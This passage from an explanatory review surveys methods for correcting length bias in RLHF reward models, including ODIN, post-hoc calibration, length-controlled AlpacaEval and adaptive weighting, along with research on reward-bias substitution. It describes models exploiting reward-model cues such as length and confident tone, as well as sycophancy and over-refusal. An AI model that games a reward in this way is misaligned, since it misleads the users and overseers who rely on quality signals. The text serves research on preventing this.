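That ratio exaggerates the problem, because checking a result can be much faster than producing it. If checking takes a thousandth as long as the work, a 27-hour task takes less than two minutes to check. At one percent, it takes 16 minutes, which is already more than raters in these studies typically spend, and at ten percent it takes 2.7 hours. A program with a complete set of tests is near the low end of this range. A research plan may take even longer to check than the high end suggests, since the only full check may be to carry out the research.

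METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where developers often need no raters. Models are not yet a good substitute for people on tasks that take judgment. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

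Long tasks create a further difficulty because both answers in a preference pair may be wrong. A model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon, by definition. If two attempts at a task succeed or fail independently, a quarter of the pairs contain no correct answer. The true share is probably higher, because attempts at the same hard task tend to fail together. A rater who has to choose between two failures cannot reward correctness, however long they spend checking. One failure may still be more useful than the other, but finding that out can take as much work as looking for the error.

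## What happens when length is removed from the reward

Developers can also keep the raters' labels and correct the reward for length. If length is the only fault in the reward, the corrected reward should follow quality. But if evaluators also rely on other easily judged cues, such as a confident tone, a model trained on the corrected reward may start to exploit those instead. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues got mixed results from balanced datasets and length penalties, and researchers have since tried to separate length from quality more carefully.

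### Two scores, one of them thrown away

In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the reward model gives each answer a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. During its training, the two scores together have to predict the rater's choice, so the usual loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w) - r_Q(x,y_l) - r_L(x,y_l)\big)$$

A second term in the loss pushes the influence of length into $r_L$:

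$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score correlates perfectly with length. During reinforcement learning, developers discard $r_L$ and use $r_Q$ alone as the reward.

The correlation between the quality score $r_Q$ and length nearly disappeared. Chen and colleagues then compared trained models at the same average answer length, so that a judge's preference for length would matter less. Models trained on $r_Q$ did better in automated evaluations than those trained on an ordinary reward. A standard length penalty also helped, but less.

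Like other length corrections, this one can also remove credit for useful detail that makes an answer longer.

### Subtracting the average score for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

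The method estimates the bonus $b$ at each length by averaging the scores of answers near that length in a large scored set. A refined version fits a smooth curve that gives more weight to answers of similar length. The method then subtracts the estimated bonus from each score.

Suppose answers of about 100 words average 1.0 points and answers of about 300 words average 1.8. For one question, a 100-word answer scores 1.5 and a 300-word answer scores 2.0. Subtracting the average for each length leaves 0.5 for the short answer and 0.2 for the long one. The long answer led by 0.5 points but now trails by 0.3, and its predicted chance of winning falls from 62% to 43%.

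Subtracting the whole 0.8-point gap between the averages is correct only if all of it is bias. If 0.6 points of the gap come from longer answers being better, the method should subtract only 0.2, and the long answer should still lead by 0.3. Huang and colleagues subtract the whole gap because they assume that true quality does not depend on length on average.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, the refined version raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2, and the models that favored length most improved the most. If longer answers had been as good as these models rated them, subtracting the length bonus should have lowered the models' benchmark scores.

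### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* applies a similar correction to an automated judge. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The benchmark's designers originally did not correct for length because people showed similar biases in the data the designers analyzed. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers much further than they probably could have exploited people's.

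The correction fits this formula to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the strengths of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$, $\phi$ is the weight on length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Because $\tanh$ levels off, extra length has little effect once one answer is much longer than the other. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. Each model has its own $\phi$, whereas the style control for Chatbot Arena uses one weight on length for all models.

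GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Controlling for length narrowed that gap, to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). Arena voters also tend to choose longer answers, so this suggests that the judge favored length more strongly than people do.

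Length still has some influence on length-controlled win rates. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was asked for answers of different lengths. They also report that training with DPO on Huang and colleagues' corrected scores gave length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than training on the original scores.

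### Training on rewritten answers

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, change the reward model's training pairs instead. They sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, then built new pairs in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites an answer to match its rival's length while keeping its meaning, for example by cutting or adding filler.
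2. It also writes versions with worse content at the original length, for example by removing details.
3. A reference reward model scores the original pair and the pairs with same-meaning rewrites. The pair counts as length-biased if the model's choice reverses in more than half of these comparisons.
4. Each length-biased pair supplies new training examples. In some, the shortened version of the old winner loses to its rival. In others, an original answer beats its worse version of equal length.

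By this test, 47.4% of the pairs were length-biased. The test counted reversals in a reward model's choices, and the longer answer had originally won in every pair, so the figure does not measure how often length decided the raters' choices. The new labels also come from these reversals, and no person compared the shortened answers with their rivals. A classifier checked that the rewrites kept their meaning, but if it missed the loss of a useful detail, the new label would be less reliable.

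Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model on about 412,000 of these examples and used it to train a language model with PPO. The language model's length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% after PPO with the original reward model. Its ordinary win rate was also higher, at 32.6% compared with 28.5%, although its answers were a little over half as long. This counts against the view that longer answers won mainly because they were better.

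The corrected reward model itself was only about as accurate as a coin toss on two benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, the correction raised its accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. Its average on the first version of RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. The correction seems to have removed a misleading cue but left the reward model with little ability to recognize the better answer, at least on these benchmarks. The large improvement in the trained model is therefore hard to explain, unless this reward model is much better at comparing the answers that came up during PPO.

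### The cost of a uniform correction

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that people want longer answers to some questions than to others, so a length correction should depend on the prompt. They trained reward models on the WebGPT data and counted errors separately according to whether the rater had chosen the shorter or the longer answer. The last column is the plain average of the two error rates.

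| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, shorter answer chosen | Errors, longer answer chosen | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% | 41.8% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
| Two scores (ODIN) | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% | 38.5% |

The two uniform corrections lowered accuracy by three to four points and more than doubled the errors on pairs where the rater chose the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs length-sensitive and conclude that existing corrections suppress a legitimate preference.

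The average error rate hardly changed. ODIN stopped the reward model from favoring longer answers, but it did not make the model noticeably better or worse at recognizing quality. Favoring longer answers had helped the model because they win more often in this dataset.

Whether this is a real loss depends on why raters chose the longer answers. If they wanted the detail, the corrected reward model fails to capture a real preference. If they had no time to check the answers, departing from their choices could be an improvement. Bu and colleagues' split cannot distinguish these cases, because it counts a pair as length-sensitive whenever the longer answer won.

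Their own method keeps both of ODIN's scores and adds a weight $w(x)$, which the reward model predicts from the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

This adaptive version had the highest accuracy and the lowest average error rate, so length evidently helps predict raters' choices more on some prompts than on others. A request to "explain to me like I'm five" may call for a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. But the weight on length could also be high where raters find answers hard to check, and a legal question might have a high weight for either reason.

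The researchers then trained models with PPO, and GPT-4o compared each with a model trained on the ordinary reward:

| Reward used in PPO | Average length in tokens | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 28% |
| Two scores (ODIN) | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length-balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |

The adaptive version won more often than it lost, with shorter answers than the model trained on the ordinary reward, which averaged 261 tokens. The ODIN version won 26% and lost 40% on length-sensitive prompts, but won 30% and lost 22% on the others. This suggests that some of what uniform corrections remove is worth keeping, although GPT-4o's judgments are not a substitute for those of the people who asked the questions.

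The adaptive method does not always improve accuracy. With LLaMA-3-8B as the base model, its reward model was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary one.

### How correcting one feature can change others

Most corrections deal with one bias at a time, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out, and researchers must identify each bias first. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can shift training pressure to another. For this to happen, the features that a reward model favors must carry some information about quality and be correlated with one another.

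The mathematics is simple in a special case from their proof. Suppose a reward is the sum of three features of an answer, namely length, confidence and true quality. The features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, each with a variance of 1. If developers remove length from the reward, the average of another feature $j$ after training changes by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\Sigma_{1j}}{\beta}$$

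where $\Sigma_{1j}$ is the covariance between length and feature $j$ in the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If confident answers tend to be short, the covariance is negative, so removing length makes the trained model more confident. If good answers tend to be long, removing length lowers quality.

This formula does not include the weight the reward gives to confidence. Confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model did not favor it, because the reward no longer encourages long answers and shorter ones happen to be more confident. A shift to another cue after a length correction therefore doesn't prove that evaluators were relying on that cue.

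Lamparth and colleagues use this case to prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot certify a correction. They construct four starting models and keep the reward, the correction and the test data the same. Quality improves with two of the models and falls with the other two, and in each pair confidence shifts with one model and stays the same with the other. The outcomes differ because they depend on correlations in the starting model's answers, but the test results are identical in all four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

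Researchers can distinguish the four cases by measuring the trained models' own answers, if they can measure quality and the other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users).

Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published works on correcting reward biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though some of these drops were found in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported better quality after training but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on quality. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence.

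### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

They used three values of $\lambda$ and trained four models with each. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues had tested.

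| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the largest penalty, the models' stated confidence in their trivia answers rose slightly, but their accuracy fell sharply. Their stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty must be responsible.

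Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a shift from length to confidence. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already prefer confident answers. But the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and only 4 of the 19 added points came from higher confidence. The other 15 came from lower accuracy, which a more confident tone alone would not explain. The estimate of that drop is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is 29% to 52%.

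The penalty probably also went beyond removing a preference for length and rewarded brevity, which could have done harm even without a shift to another cue. Lamparth and colleagues chose fixed values of $\lambda$ instead of estimating how much the reward model favored length, and both penalties made answers shorter than they were before training. In a separate test, this reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.13) among answers to the same prompt.

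The experiment used one dataset, one reward model and one starting model. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether training came to rely more on confidence. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help test this, because if confidence rose just as much, brevity alone would explain the rise.

Evidence about other cues is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so penalizing length could encourage sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, the models did not become significantly more likely to change their answers when a user objected. In another experiment they cite, models still refused too often after a length penalty, which does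 not suggest overconfidence.

### Correct on average, wrong for each question

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' method with five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers to a question. Across all answers together, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. Among answers to the same question, that average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the four newer reward models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

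This probably happens because the method estimates its length bonus from all questions together, although some need longer answers than others. Subtracting the bonus then penalizes length too much among answers to the same question.

Correcting the scores mostly had little effect on quality. Answers chosen with corrected scores had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against those chosen with the original scores. The largest loss was on grade-school math, where one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other cues in this test, so it is evidence that the correction was poorly targeted, not that other cues replaced length.

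### Does substitution point to a lack of time?

Substitution can occur whenever a reward is an imperfect measure of quality and its features are correlated. Such a reward could come from hurried raters, careful raters who like a confident tone, or a reward model that learns too little from good labels. None of these corrections gave raters more time, so even clear evidence of substitution would not show that a lack of time was the original cause.

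Lamparth and colleagues cite more direct evidence from research on raters, in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. This fits the idea that raters rely on cues that are easy to judge when they don't check, but it doesn't show that more time would help them find the errors.

Researchers could help identify the cause here too by randomly assigning raters short or long time limits and training a separate, uncorrected reward model on each group's labels. If the cause is lack of time, the model trained on the slower judgments should rely less on both length and confident tone. If the cause is how reward models learn, the two models should rely on these cues to about the same extent.
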